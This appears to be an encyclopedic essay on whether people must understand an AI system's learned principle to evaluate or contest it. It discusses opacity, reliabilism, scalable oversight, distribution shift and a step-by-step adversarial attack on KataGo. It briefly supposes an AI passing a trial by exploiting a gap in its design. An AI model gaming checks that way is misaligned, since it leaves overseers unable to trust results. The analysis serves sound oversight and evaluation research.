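# Whether humans must understand a principle an AI has learned in order to evaluate and challenge it

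## What it means to understand, evaluate and challenge a learned principle

Machine-learning systems often make decisions using rules, weightings or concepts that no programmer wrote into them. These are learned principles, and people may rely on one every day without being able to put it into words. Philosophers of science and AI safety researchers have asked how much of a learned principle a person must understand to judge it or object to it.

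To illustrate these terms, suppose a road authority looks after 4,000 bridges but can closely inspect only 400 a year. Its engineers used to choose the 400. Then the authority bought a system that ranks all 4,000 by urgency, using each bridge's age, materials, traffic, weather, photographs and repair history. For five years, half the inspections have come from the system's list and half from the engineers' list, and inspectors have found serious defects more often in the system's half. The system gives no reasons for its rankings, and nobody knows how it arrives at them. The engineers would have picked some of the bridges near the top themselves, but others look sound until someone drills into them.

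The system is opaque: people cannot follow the steps that lead from a bridge's file to its rank. They can still enter past or made-up bridges and watch how the ranks change, which gives them behavioural evidence. If the seller adds a chat window and the system generates a statement there that it ranks bridges by drainage, that statement is a self-report. It is a faithful explanation only if drainage really drove the ranking, which a plausible statement does not establish. The chief engineer, who must accept or reject the list, is the judge (in AI research, a weaker AI model sometimes has this role). A town whose only bridge is ranked 3,950th may want to contest the ranking, which means objecting through a procedure that can change it, not just complaining publicly.

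Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, starts with AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and a high fraction of the predictions that researchers have compared with data were highly accurate. Beisbart thinks people are justified in believing the next prediction too, at least as an excellent approximation.

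### How training produces a principle that nobody wrote

According to Space Daily's *The strange truth about today's most powerful AI* (2026), the builders of such systems can write down the architecture, the training procedure and the objective, but they cannot fully explain how the finished model arrives at many of its answers.

The gap comes from the way training works. The bridge system's developers choose a formula f(x; w) that turns a bridge's data x into an urgency score. The letter w stands for the weights, perhaps several million adjustable numbers, which start out random. The developers also choose a measure of error, L(w), which is large when the scores disagree with what inspectors actually found. A computer then repeats one small step, millions of times:

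w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w) is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is a small step size, so each repetition changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. The developers wrote f, L and η, but the final w comes from repeating this step. The learned principle is whatever regularity the formula follows with those final weights.

The developers can print out every weight, but they cannot tell from reading several million numbers whether road salt raises a bridge's rank. The procedure adjusts the weights to agree with the records, not to promote bridge safety as such. If past inspectors looked harder at bridges near their depot, and so found more defects there, distance from the depot helps to reduce the error just as rust does, and the final weights may reflect both.

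The authority could have avoided the problem by using an interpretable model, with so few criteria that a person can apply it in their head. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable*, reports the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril's argument that legislators could require such models at least wherever they perform as well as black boxes. That seems right, but the bridge example is about cases where interpretable models perform worse, so suppose that the authority tried short checklists and they found fewer defects.

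### Five things a person may understand

"Do people understand the system?" is too vague to answer. *Machine understanding* (2026), an article on what AI systems understand, treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and the same care helps when the one doing the understanding is a person. A learned principle offers at least five targets:

- What would count as success. The chief engineer knows that a good list sends inspectors to bridges with dangerous defects.
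- What the system will do in a new case. A clerk who has read five years of lists may guess quite well where a new bridge will land.
- What the principle says. Perhaps steel bridges below a salted slope rank high if their joints face north.
- Why it works. Perhaps meltwater carries the salt into joints that never dry out.
- How the machinery computes it, that is, which weights and intermediate calculations turn the file into a rank.

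People can have some of these and lack the others. The clerk predicts well but couldn't state the principle. An engineer might learn the principle about north-facing joints without knowing why such joints fail. The diabetes drug metformin is a real example. Carter points out in *The Legibility Problem* that millions of people have taken it over some 70 years, although nobody fully understands how it acts in the body. Doctors know what the drug is for and roughly what it will do, but they only partly know why.

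Carter, a computational biologist, uses "legibility problem" to mean the risk that AI-generated science becomes incompatible with human understanding, because AI systems may express it in concepts that do not map onto human ones. Mechanistic interpretability addresses a different problem: it tries to work out what happens inside neural networks. Researchers might be able to trace every calculation in a network but not understand the theory it produces, or the reverse.

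Carter also holds that people cannot deploy discoveries they cannot interpret, since every discovery has to pass through laboratories, clinics and regulators. Metformin is a difficult case for this claim. Carter replies that the drug came out of a long chain of human work, from herbal medicine through animal studies to clinical trials, and that legibility is a matter of degree. But that work mostly supplied evidence that the drug does what doctors want. So the example shows that people need something from the list above before they act, but leaves open whether they need to know why the drug works.

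### Opacity

Philosophers call part of this problem epistemic opacity, a term that well predates the current wave of AI. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". The process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

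On this definition, opacity is relative to a person and a time. The bridge system may be opaque to the chief engineer today and less so to a research team in two years. The definition is also strict, since not knowing a single relevant element is enough to make the system opaque. Humphreys leaves what counts as "relevant" to depend on the kind of process. A proof step that one mathematician needs spelled out may seem too trivial to mention to another. Humphreys notes a similar old dispute about whether users of scientific instruments must know what happens between input and display to know that the display shows something real. Someone who thinks that only the quality of the ranks matters could say that the chief engineer already knows everything relevant, and that the bridge system is not opaque at all. The definition therefore doesn't settle how much people need to understand, because they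 can still disagree about what is relevant.

In an earlier article, Beisbart treated opacity as a matter of degree, defining a method as opaque to the extent that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that most accounts trace opacity to some limit in people, such as lack of skill, and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning has a different origin. If so, training engineers better would not remove that opacity.

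The history of simulations, which Humphreys was writing about, offers less reassurance about machine learning than some people take from it. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) recalls that physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by running many random trials, even though the simulations were inscrutable in practice. But the physicists had written the model that the computer ran, so they knew what it assumed about the world even when they could not follow the computation. The road authority lacks that knowledge too. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* applies Humphreys's definition of opacity to machine learning and finds a high degree of it.

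### Three evaluations and three targets of challenge

Evaluating the bridge system may mean asking whether it is accurate, where it fails, or whether the authority should use it here. These questions can have different answers. Suppose that twelve of the 4,000 bridges hang from a type of cable that hardly appears in the records, and that the system always ranks them last. They make up only 0.3 per cent of the total, so they barely affect the system's average accuracy, and it is dangerous despite being accurate on average. Finding the fault takes a deliberate search, and searches differ in their detection rate, which is the share of real faults they would find. A clean result from an audit that finds half of all faults is only mildly reassuring.

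Whether the authority should use the system depends on the system's faults, what the authority would do without it, and the consequences of the decision. A ranking may be good enough for deciding where to send inspectors, but not for closing a bridge when that would cut off a village.

Challenges also differ in their target. The town at place 3,950 can challenge that one output by sending in a photograph of a new crack, which requires knowledge of its own bridge but not of the principle. It can challenge the principle itself, for instance by arguing that distance from a depot is no reason to inspect anything. For that it needs some idea of what the principle is, or at least behavioural evidence, such as a test in which the same bridge moves up the list when someone changes its recorded location to one closer to a depot. Or the town can challenge the system's authority to decide, by arguing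 that no ranking without reasons should guide public spending, however accurate it is. This is the broadest objection and requires the least knowledge of the principle, because the town only has to know that nobody can give the reasons.

Much of what an objector wants to know is recorded outside the model's weights. The essay *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (2026) calls a system practically intelligible when people can put meaningful questions to it. Its list of such questions includes what information an assessment rests on, what the designers set the system to optimise, how uncertain the answer is and who bears responsibility for harm. The road authority could answer most of these from its own files. The hard one is which assumptions underlie the ranking, because to answer it the authority would have to know what the principle is.

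### Scalable oversight

AI safety researchers face the same difficulty in practice. They study it as scalable oversight, which means developing methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, an essay from that field, adds that these methods should keep working even if the AI is very smart and knowledgeable.

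The essay puts more weight on the mundane problem of limited human time than on the more familiar reason for such methods, which is that some actions have properties too subtle for people ever to grasp. People could understand any one of an AI system's actions if they spent long enough on it, but the system takes too many actions for anyone to spend that long on all of them. The aim is then to get better judgements for the same amount of human time. In the bridge example, an engineer who needed a week to work out why one bridge ranks where it does would need more than eighty working years for a single year's list.

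An action that would take a project's whole budget to check is as good as incomprehensible, so in extreme cases it matters little whether the obstacle is cost or comprehension. In less extreme cases, the two obstacles call for different plans. If the obstacle is cost, researchers can still produce a few careful judgements of their own and test cheaper methods against them, and developers might train a system on fewer and much more expensive human judgements. If the obstacle is comprehension, there may be no trustworthy judgements to start from. The essay's view that cost will be the main obstacle for early powerful systems depends on its forecast that those systems will not be much smarter than people.

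Readers of the essay asked what "understanding an action" means. One reply was that the judge needs to know how good the proposed answer to a problem is, but not what the best answer would be. For a program that solves mazes, it is probably enough to see where it ends up and how long its route was. The bridge inspectors meet this modest standard whenever they test a bridge by drilling into it, even if they would never have chosen that bridge themselves.

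### Two opposed answers

Humphreys used the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the general problem of how humans can understand and evaluate computational methods that go beyond human abilities. The problem is now discussed outside philosophy journals too. In June 2026 *Science* published an editorial by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss technical university EPFL, who warned that people may come to depend on systems they can "neither adequately understand nor effectively guide". According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, Horvitz and West want people to keep enough insight for meaningful oversight, but do not ask anyone to understand every parameter. They think that even partial understanding helps to catch risks early. They also worry that people will gradually lose interest in understanding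 AI at all.

One answer is that people need only know what success is and have a way to check for it. When the inspectors drilled, they found the defects. If the authority had refused to use any principle its engineers could not follow, many of those defects would still be there, and the people driving over them would have gained nothing from the refusal. Chess players trust engines whose moves they don't understand. Mathematicians have accepted a computer-checked AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it is almost unreadable. Philosophers have developed a version of this answer called computational reliabilism, which holds that a computed result deserves belief when the process behind it is reliable.

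The case for requiring human understanding is that a check covers only what somebody thought to check. In October 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao asked an audience how comfortable they would be with a cancer treatment produced by an AI if it had a formal certificate of correctness and a successful phase 3 trial, but no human understood how the AI had found it. Critics said that a patient with stage 4 cancer would of course take it. Hullman (2026), in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, replies that the trial itself may be flawed, and the AI may have got the treatment through by exploiting a gap in its design. In Hullman's view, people who defend understanding as a valuable state of mind, separate from the cure, have already lost the argument. Hullman argues that what matters is whether, when something goes wrong, anyone can describe what the claim rested on and respond to a challenge. Mario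 Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics, goes further and calls solutions that physicists cannot understand unacceptable, because the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles (Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns*, 2026).

Hullman's point also applies to the bridges. The authority counts serious defects found as a proxy for its real goal, which is bridges that stay up. A principle could do well on the count by favouring defects that inspectors find easily over the rarer ones that bring a bridge down. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, describes a similar gap in mathematics, where solving problems was a fair proxy for the field's deeper goals while proofs were scarce but, in Tao's view, no longer is. An engineer who knew what the principle was might spot its bias towards easily found defects in advance, but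 could not detect it from the count alone.

Both camps accept that a person must understand what would count as success. They disagree about whether anyone can define success so fully that a principle which passes every check has no important undetected flaws. This is easy for a chess engine, because the rules define a win. It is much less clear for the bridges, where the authority may not learn what its measure of success left out until a bridge falls.

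## Judging a principle by its track record

The least demanding way to judge the bridge system is to count how often it has been right. This requires only the first of the five kinds of understanding listed earlier (knowing what counts as success) and inspectors who can find a dangerous defect. How much a good count should reassure anyone is partly a philosophical question and partly an arithmetical one.

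### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 1979 that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone who sees a tree in good light is justified in believing that a tree is there, even if they know nothing about the retina. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended this idea to computers with computational reliabilism. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) quotes Durán and Formanek's definition, under which a person's belief is justified if it results from a reliable computational process, even if the person does not understand that process.

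In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) calls a system reliable if its outputs are true, or at least scientifically valid, most of the time. Reliability in this sense is a propensity to get things right across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet, and a good track record is only one kind of evidence for it. Durán groups the evidence into three "reliability indicators": the system's technical performance, its connection to established scientific concepts and theories, and its reception among the people who debate and try to replicate its results.

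One of Durán's examples shows why performance is not enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 ID photographs. About 1,120 showed people without criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network learned to tell the groups apart with an AUC of 0.954. AUC is the chance that a system scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To rule out memorisation, Wu and Zhang retrained the network with the labels shuffled at random, and its accuracy fell to 48 per cent. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

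Durán holds that nobody is justified in believing on this basis that a person is a criminal, however high the score. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network contained nothing about either. That verdict seems right, but Durán could reach it only by knowing that the network used faces and nothing else. So the second indicator requires some understanding of the principle, or at least of what it could depend on.

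### Durán's case against explanations

It may seem easier to make the system explain itself. Durán has two objections to relying on that, a regress and a charge of bootstrapping. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, set out the regress with a program that classifies skin cancers:

1. Program A sorts pictures of moles into types of cancer, and doctors cannot follow how.
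2. Developers add a program P, which displays what A supposedly relied on, such as the size, shape and colour of the mole.
3. A doctor who accepts this display needs some reason to believe that P describes A correctly.
4. The doctor has only the display itself, and P may have left out variables that mattered to A.
5. If the developers add another program to explain P, the doctor needs a reason to believe that one too.

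In the talk slides *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*, Durán concludes that the regress ends in paralysis because no belief ever gets established.

The regress shows that an explanation needs evidence of its own. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley 2025) supports this concern by citing experiments in which explanation methods produced intuitively reassuring explanations even for untrained networks. But the regress can stop at step 4. If P's display gives colour as the reason, the doctor can recolour the mole in the picture and see whether A's answer changes. After enough such tests, P has a track record, which a reliabilist should accept as grounds for trusting it.

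The regress also threatens reliabilism. The bridge system's record depends on the inspectors, and somebody might ask how anyone knows that the inspectors are reliable. Goldman would answer that they only have to *be* reliable, whether or not anyone can show it. But a defender of explanations can say the same about P, and Durán and Formanek cannot use Goldman's answer anyway because they expect people to give explicit reasons for thinking that a process is reliable, as Schmidt and Blatt point out.

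Some models are simple enough to read directly, so they need no P and the regress never starts. Durán's *Hacia una epistemología de algoritmos* names both the regress and a bootstrapping objection, which does apply to these models. It holds that the functions that produced an output cannot also be the evidence that the output is true. Durán borrows an illustration from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a map of the pixels that mattered supports the answer "husky" no better than "transverse flute".

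This is a good objection to using a principle as evidence for itself, but it doesn't apply to using explanations to find grounds for rejecting a principle. If the engineers read that distance from the depot lowers a bridge's rank, they can compare this with what they know about bridges and see that something is wrong. In answer to a related proposal, Durán argues that the justification then comes from knowledge outside the algorithm. That is true, but the engineers cannot apply their outside knowledge to a principle until they have some idea of what it is.

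### The comparison with medicines

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) argues that doctors often cannot justify their own recommendations from causal knowledge of the field. The paper therefore objects to requiring that kind of justification, in addition to accuracy, before trusting a medical system. Like metformin, the psychiatric drug lithium works for reasons that nobody fully understands. If good trials are enough reason to trust lithium, it is hard to see why they should not be enough for a diagnostic program.

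The comparison with drugs is a strong argument for testing, but the bridge system has not been tested as rigorously as drugs are. In a drug trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or an alternative, so they can attribute a difference in outcomes to the drug. The road authority has only compared two lists, neither of which was chosen at random.

A drug is also the same substance in every tablet, so a trial with 1,000 patients tests one thing 1,000 times. The bridge system produces a new verdict for each bridge. If its principle treats cable bridges differently from concrete ones, 900 successes with concrete bridges are almost no evidence about cable bridges. This difference is one of degree, because a drug that helps most patients may harm a few. But doctors usually know something about when to expect harm. For example, they know that lithium becomes toxic at levels not far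 above the effective ones, so they measure it in the patient's blood. Such knowledge is part of the reason they can use a drug without understanding its mechanism.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the authority draws 1,000 of the system's verdicts at random, sends inspectors to check each one, and finds no serious mistakes. That sounds excellent. To see how much it proves, let p be the true rate of serious mistakes and n the number of independent checks. The chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

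(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 1,000 clean checks the bound is 0.3 per cent, which still allows for up to twelve serious mistakes in every ranking of 4,000 bridges. Twelve is also the number of bridges with the unusual cable that the system always ranks last, and a random test of this size would miss all of them about one time in twenty.

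The numbers get worse for rarer cases. If the kind of case that kills people makes up one verdict in 10,000, the chance that 1,000 checks include at least one is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5 per cent. More than nine times out of ten, then, the test contains no such case, and its result will be the same whether the system handles these cases perfectly or gets every one of them wrong. To have a 95 per cent chance of including one, the authority would need about 30,000 checks. At 400 inspections a year, that would take 75 years.

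Even these figures assume that the checks are independent. If the 1,000 verdicts concern 50 groups of near-identical motorway bridges, the evidence may be closer to 50 independent checks than to 1,000.

Humphreys, whose definition of opacity started much of this debate, raised a related problem for reliabilism. Some errors, which he called statistically insignificant but serious, are too rare to alter a system's success rate but so bad that people should stop trusting the system. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, accepts that this challenge is real and replies that people should first check whether the error was random. If it does not recur when they run the system again under similar conditions, it may have been bad luck, and they can go on trusting the system. If it recurs, they should look for a reliability indicator that was inadequate, incorrect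 or missing.

One of Durán's examples is NarxCare, an American system that wrongly flagged a patient as misusing prescription drugs. The pharmacy records listed medicines for the patient's pets under the patient's name, and nobody had assessed whether the system could distinguish pets' prescriptions from their owners'.

Rerunning a program is a weak test for many trained networks because they give the same output every time they receive the same input. It will show that an error is systematic, but not what caused it. To find the missing indicator in the NarxCare case, somebody had to discover that the system was counting the pets' medicines. Durán's reply explains how people can rationally restore their trust after a disaster, but it requires some of the understanding that reliabilism was meant to make unnecessary, and it doesn't protect the first patient harmed.

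### Changed conditions

The 3/n bound applies to future cases only if they come from the same source as the tested ones. Machine-learning researchers call a change of source dataset shift or distribution shift. Hatherley gives several medical examples. A hospital replaces the software that stores its patient records, so the same facts reach the model in a different format. A neighbourhood gentrifies, and its hospital sees different diseases. A celebrity announces a rare diagnosis, and many more people come in to be checked for it.

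The Ariane 5 rocket is an older example from ordinary software. Its guidance system reused modules that had worked on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after its first launch, the rocket broke up because the software had tried to store a number for horizontal velocity that was too large for its format. Ariane 4's flights had never produced so large a number. Durán notes that the guidance system counted as reliable on its record up to that moment.

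Learned principles are especially likely to fail on unfamiliar cases, because training adjusts the weights only to the cases in the data. In 2025 Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5 from the training data of the AI weather model FourCastNet, retrained it, and tested it on category 5 storms. It underestimated them. A physicist can apply the equations for a moderate storm to a violent one, but the model had learned nothing that extended that far. It did better when the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, which suggests that it could apply what it had learned about strong storms elsewhere. So judging whether a principle will hold in a new case requires asking whether the training data included relevantly similar cases, and what counts as relevant depends on the principle.

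A system's track record can fail to carry over to a new place, just as it can fail to hold over time. A preprint of Durán's chapter *Beyond transparency* (2025) discusses Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. Durán concludes that a system may be reliable only locally. But he also mentions reports that IBM had exaggerated the system's abilities to begin with, so the change of place may not fully explain the poor results.

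Durán's remedy for changed conditions is to let people keep relying on an indicator in a new context as long as the facts that made it a good indicator still hold there. This is sensible, but somebody has to know what those facts are. In Durán's own example, a face-recognition program identifies people by the curve of the mouth. Anyone who knows this can predict that the program will fail when people wear surgical masks, while someone who knows only its success rate has no reason to think that masks matter more than hats.

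### Several principles, one record

Suppose the region's salt lorries all start from the depot, so the roads near it get the most salt. One principle might rank bridges by how much salt they receive, and another by how close they are to the depot. Both would give every bridge in the records the same rank.

The record then cannot help anyone choose between them. In terms of probability, the evidence changes the odds of one hypothesis against another only by the ratio

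P(record | salt principle) / P(record | depot principle)

and here that ratio is 1. Whatever odds the chief engineer gave before the five years of inspections, they should give the same odds afterwards. Another thousand tests on the same roads would not help. The principles will part company only when something separates salt from distance, for example when the authority opens a new depot on the other side of the region. From then on, a system that had learned the depot principle would send inspectors to the wrong bridges.

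Researchers call this underspecification, because the data and the tests do not specify which principle the system should have learned. In a well-known case, a program told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, which worked as well as fur or head shape as long as the wolves stood in snow. Chance can decide which principle a system learns. Hatherley cites evidence that presenting the same training data in a different order can produce a substantially different model.

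Someone who can state the competing principles can choose a test case that distinguishes them, such as a bridge far from the depot on a heavily salted road. They can also ask which principle is more plausible. Both require at least a guess about what the system might have learned.

### Updates

When conditions change, people often retrain the system on newer data. Strictly speaking, though, the old track record covers only the old weights. The updated system has no record yet, so the authority can carry over its confidence only to the extent that it has reason to think the two systems behave alike.

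Hatherley calls the resulting problem "update opacity", meaning that even experts cannot tell why the new version answers the same input differently from the old one. A doctor may see two patients with identical symptoms and histories, one before an update and one after, and get two different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis is not always better. If two hospitals retrain their copies separately, the doctor could even get both diagnoses on the same day.

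One measure of the problem is the compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old bridge system was right about 950 test bridges out of 1,000, and the new one is right about 960, including 912 of the original 950. The new version is more accurate overall, but its compatibility score is 912/950, or 96 per cent, and it gets 38 bridges wrong that the old version judged correctly. Those 38 matter because people learn from experience when to trust a system. Hatherley reports research in which updates disrupted this learned sense, and people and system together performed worse until the users had adjusted.

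### The asthma patients

In all these cases, a system's good record fails to carry over. Outcome data can also make a dangerous principle look better with every test. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, which could help hospitals decide whom to admit. According to a summary by Verma and Gill (2021), neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature of the patient a single visible weight, so on track record alone the neural networks were the clear choice.

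Other researchers had trained a system that produced readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. No lung doctor would accept this as medical advice, but the pattern in the data was real. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) explains that doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk, so they treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek help sooner. The treatment worked so well that a smaller share of them died than in the general population.

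Rich Caruana, who worked on the neural networks, reasoned that they had probably learned the same asthma pattern. A hospital that used them to decide on admissions might have sent asthmatics home. The team could perhaps have removed the asthma problem from a network, but Caruana worried more about other bad patterns it might contain that the rule-based system had not happened to reveal. The project used logistic regression despite its lower score. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but people could see the weight on asthma and change it.

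The accuracy test could not have caught this error. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and had received the same care. With invented numbers, suppose that 10 in 100 pneumonia patients die overall, that 5 in 100 asthmatics die when they get intensive care, and that 20 in 100 would die without it. The data support an estimate of

P(death | asthma, usual care) = 5%

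but the hospital deciding whether to send someone home needs to know

P(death | asthma, sent home) = 20%

More data would only make the 5 per cent figure more precise. The mistake would start to show in the record once the hospital had acted on it and asthmatics had begun to die. The researchers also couldn't ethically collect the right data in advance, because that would mean withholding care from people who needed it.

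Some two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They used a type of model that adds up separate contributions:

g(risk) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here g is a fixed function that puts the risk on a convenient scale, and β₀ is a starting value. Each fᵢ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a map for a pair of features. A doctor can inspect each curve and redraw a bad one. A talk abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that the new model was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks and showed the asthma pattern. It also showed other patterns that nobody had been looking for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, lists histories of chest pain and heart disease, both of which appeared to lower the risk.

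Caruana adds that the unrepaired model works well for health insurers. They want to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and asthmatics who receive that care do die less often. The same principle, in the same system, is correct for this purpose but could kill people if used for another.

A reliabilist could fairly reply that expert knowledge is one of Durán's indicators, so the theory already allows for the doctors' objection. But the doctors could not object until they saw the rule. With an opaque network, they could have entered the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and compared the scores. They would not have needed to read the network's weights, but somebody would have had to think of testing asthma, then chest pain, and so on, without ever being sure that they had tested everything relevant.

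The pneumonia case also bears on a complaint that *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, by Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, sets out to answer, which is that preferring interpretable systems reduces accuracy and may therefore be a "lethal prejudice". In the 1990s the pneumonia project accepted a worse score in exchange for readability. The later model was readable without that loss of accuracy, at least on this data set. In the bridge example, the readable alternatives do find fewer defects, so the authority still has to choose between readability and accuracy. Its system could also have a version of the asthma problem. If crews repaint bridges made of a notoriously bad steel every spring, inspectors will find few defects on them, and the system may learn to treat bad steel as a sign of safety, which might lead the authority to cancel the repainting.

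### Independent checks and disagreements

We can usually supplement a track record with other evidence. Astronomers reconstruct images of black holes from sparse radio data that fit many different pictures, and they cannot go and look to see which is right. Machine learning could speed up this work. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue that astronomers can establish that machine learning methods are reliable without explaining them, but should trust them only where other methods provide independent checks.

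Much depends on whether the check is independent. Some proposed networks would learn from simulations of the hot plasma around a black hole. Doboszewski and Elder judge the simulations for Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, to be opaque themselves, and they attribute the problem to the simulations rather than the networks. A check that relied on the same simulations could share their errors. For the bridges, drilling is an independent check, unlike a second program that learned from the same inspection records.

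Checks can also conflict, and the hardest conflict is between a system and an expert. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that if AI systems become more accurate and reliable than doctors, doctors will have a prima facie duty to align their verdicts with the systems'. Reliabilism supports the same conclusion, since it favors deferring to whichever is more reliable. Hatherley objects that it is often unclear whether the system or the doctor is more reliable. The system may do better across the whole population while the doctor does better with local patients or with one particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over the others. Hatherley also says that systems demonstrably more reliable than experts are rare. That may change, but the problem of choosing a comparison will remain however good the systems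 get.

The authority can learn something by looking only at the disagreements. Suppose the engineers and the system disagree about 200 bridges and the inspectors side with the system on 130 of them. Then deferring to the system in a disagreement is right 65 per cent of the time, which is a more useful figure than either side's overall accuracy. But if the 70 cases the system got wrong include every disagreement about a cable bridge, the engineers should trust their own judgment on cable bridges. They will notice this only if they think to sort the disagreements by type of bridge, and a handful of cases may be too few to show a pattern.

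### Who has to know that a system is reliable

Schmidt and Blatt argue that reliability, in the sense that justifies belief, belongs to the computer and its user together. This matters here because "the authority" judging a principle has so far been treated as one person with one body of knowledge. In their example, a rescue robot's screen shows the message "door, 100%". A newcomer concludes that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits is more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable process for another.

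The robot can also draw a map of radiation for police officers searching a suspected bomb laboratory. The map works for radiation from solid objects, and an officer who doesn't know this may misread it in a room contaminated by something that isn't solid. Officers can use the map without knowing how the software computes it, but they have to know the conditions in which it doesn't work. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) suggests a comparison with dogs, whose handlers work closely with them without being able to see how they make decisions.

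Schmidt and Blatt also think the required success rate depends on the stakes. A rate good enough for sorting holiday photographs is too low for finding a radiation source. Durán's theory sets no threshold, and Durán's slides list further open questions, including how much weight each indicator should get and what to do when indicators conflict. Two careful people could therefore disagree about whether the bridge system is reliable, even with the same evidence.

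Most users, and most people who drive over bridges, cannot assess any of this. Schmidt and Blatt would leave it to independent certifiers that test systems against recognised standards and remain open to public criticism. Besides the track record, certifiers would need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which lists the system's main parts, how they interact, the problems its developers expect and what they have done about them. For the bridge system, this document could include a warning that the records contain almost no bridges with the unusual cable. It could not include the learned principle, because the developers don't know it either.

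## Searching for faults in a principle nobody can state

Certifiers who cannot write down the bridge system's principle can still look for cases where it fails. Suppose an engineer makes up a file for a cable bridge with two snapped cables, and the system ranks it 3,990th out of 4,000. Without knowing the principle, the engineer has shown that it fails for at least one bridge that needs urgent attention.

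No number of successes can rule out an exception, and one exception refutes a general claim. How much a failure refutes depends on the claim. If the seller said only that the system finds more defects than the engineers do, one failure on an invented bridge changes little. If the authority was about to stop inspecting the bottom thousand bridges, the same failure should halt the plan.

To refute a principle they don't understand, people must also be able to recognise a failure without the system's help. Any engineer knows that snapped cables are dangerous. But if the system gives a low rank to a bridge that the engineers merely find worrying, it may be wrong, or it may be detecting something they missed, which is what the authority bought it to do.

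### How a weak player beat a superhuman one

In the board game Go the rules settle who has won, however strange the moves were. That made Go a good place to look for faults in a principle far beyond human skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, to do nothing but beat it:

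1. They froze a copy of KataGo, so that its play would not change.
2. The adversary started with random weights and played the frozen copy again and again. Training used only the adversary's own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. To look ahead, the adversary ran KataGo's network on possible positions to see what KataGo would play. It could do this for any position but had no access to the weights.
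4. Whenever the adversary won often enough, the researchers gave it a harder opponent, either a later version of KataGo or one that searched further ahead.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by steering games into positions where KataGo passed too early and lost on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule about when KataGo may pass, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

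Wang and colleagues ran the training again and got a different attack. The new adversary induced KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. They estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. When KataGo used ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

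The adversary played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, so its wins came from exploiting a specific fault in KataGo. Professionals and enthusiasts had been playing against KataGo and analysing games with it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the fault before.

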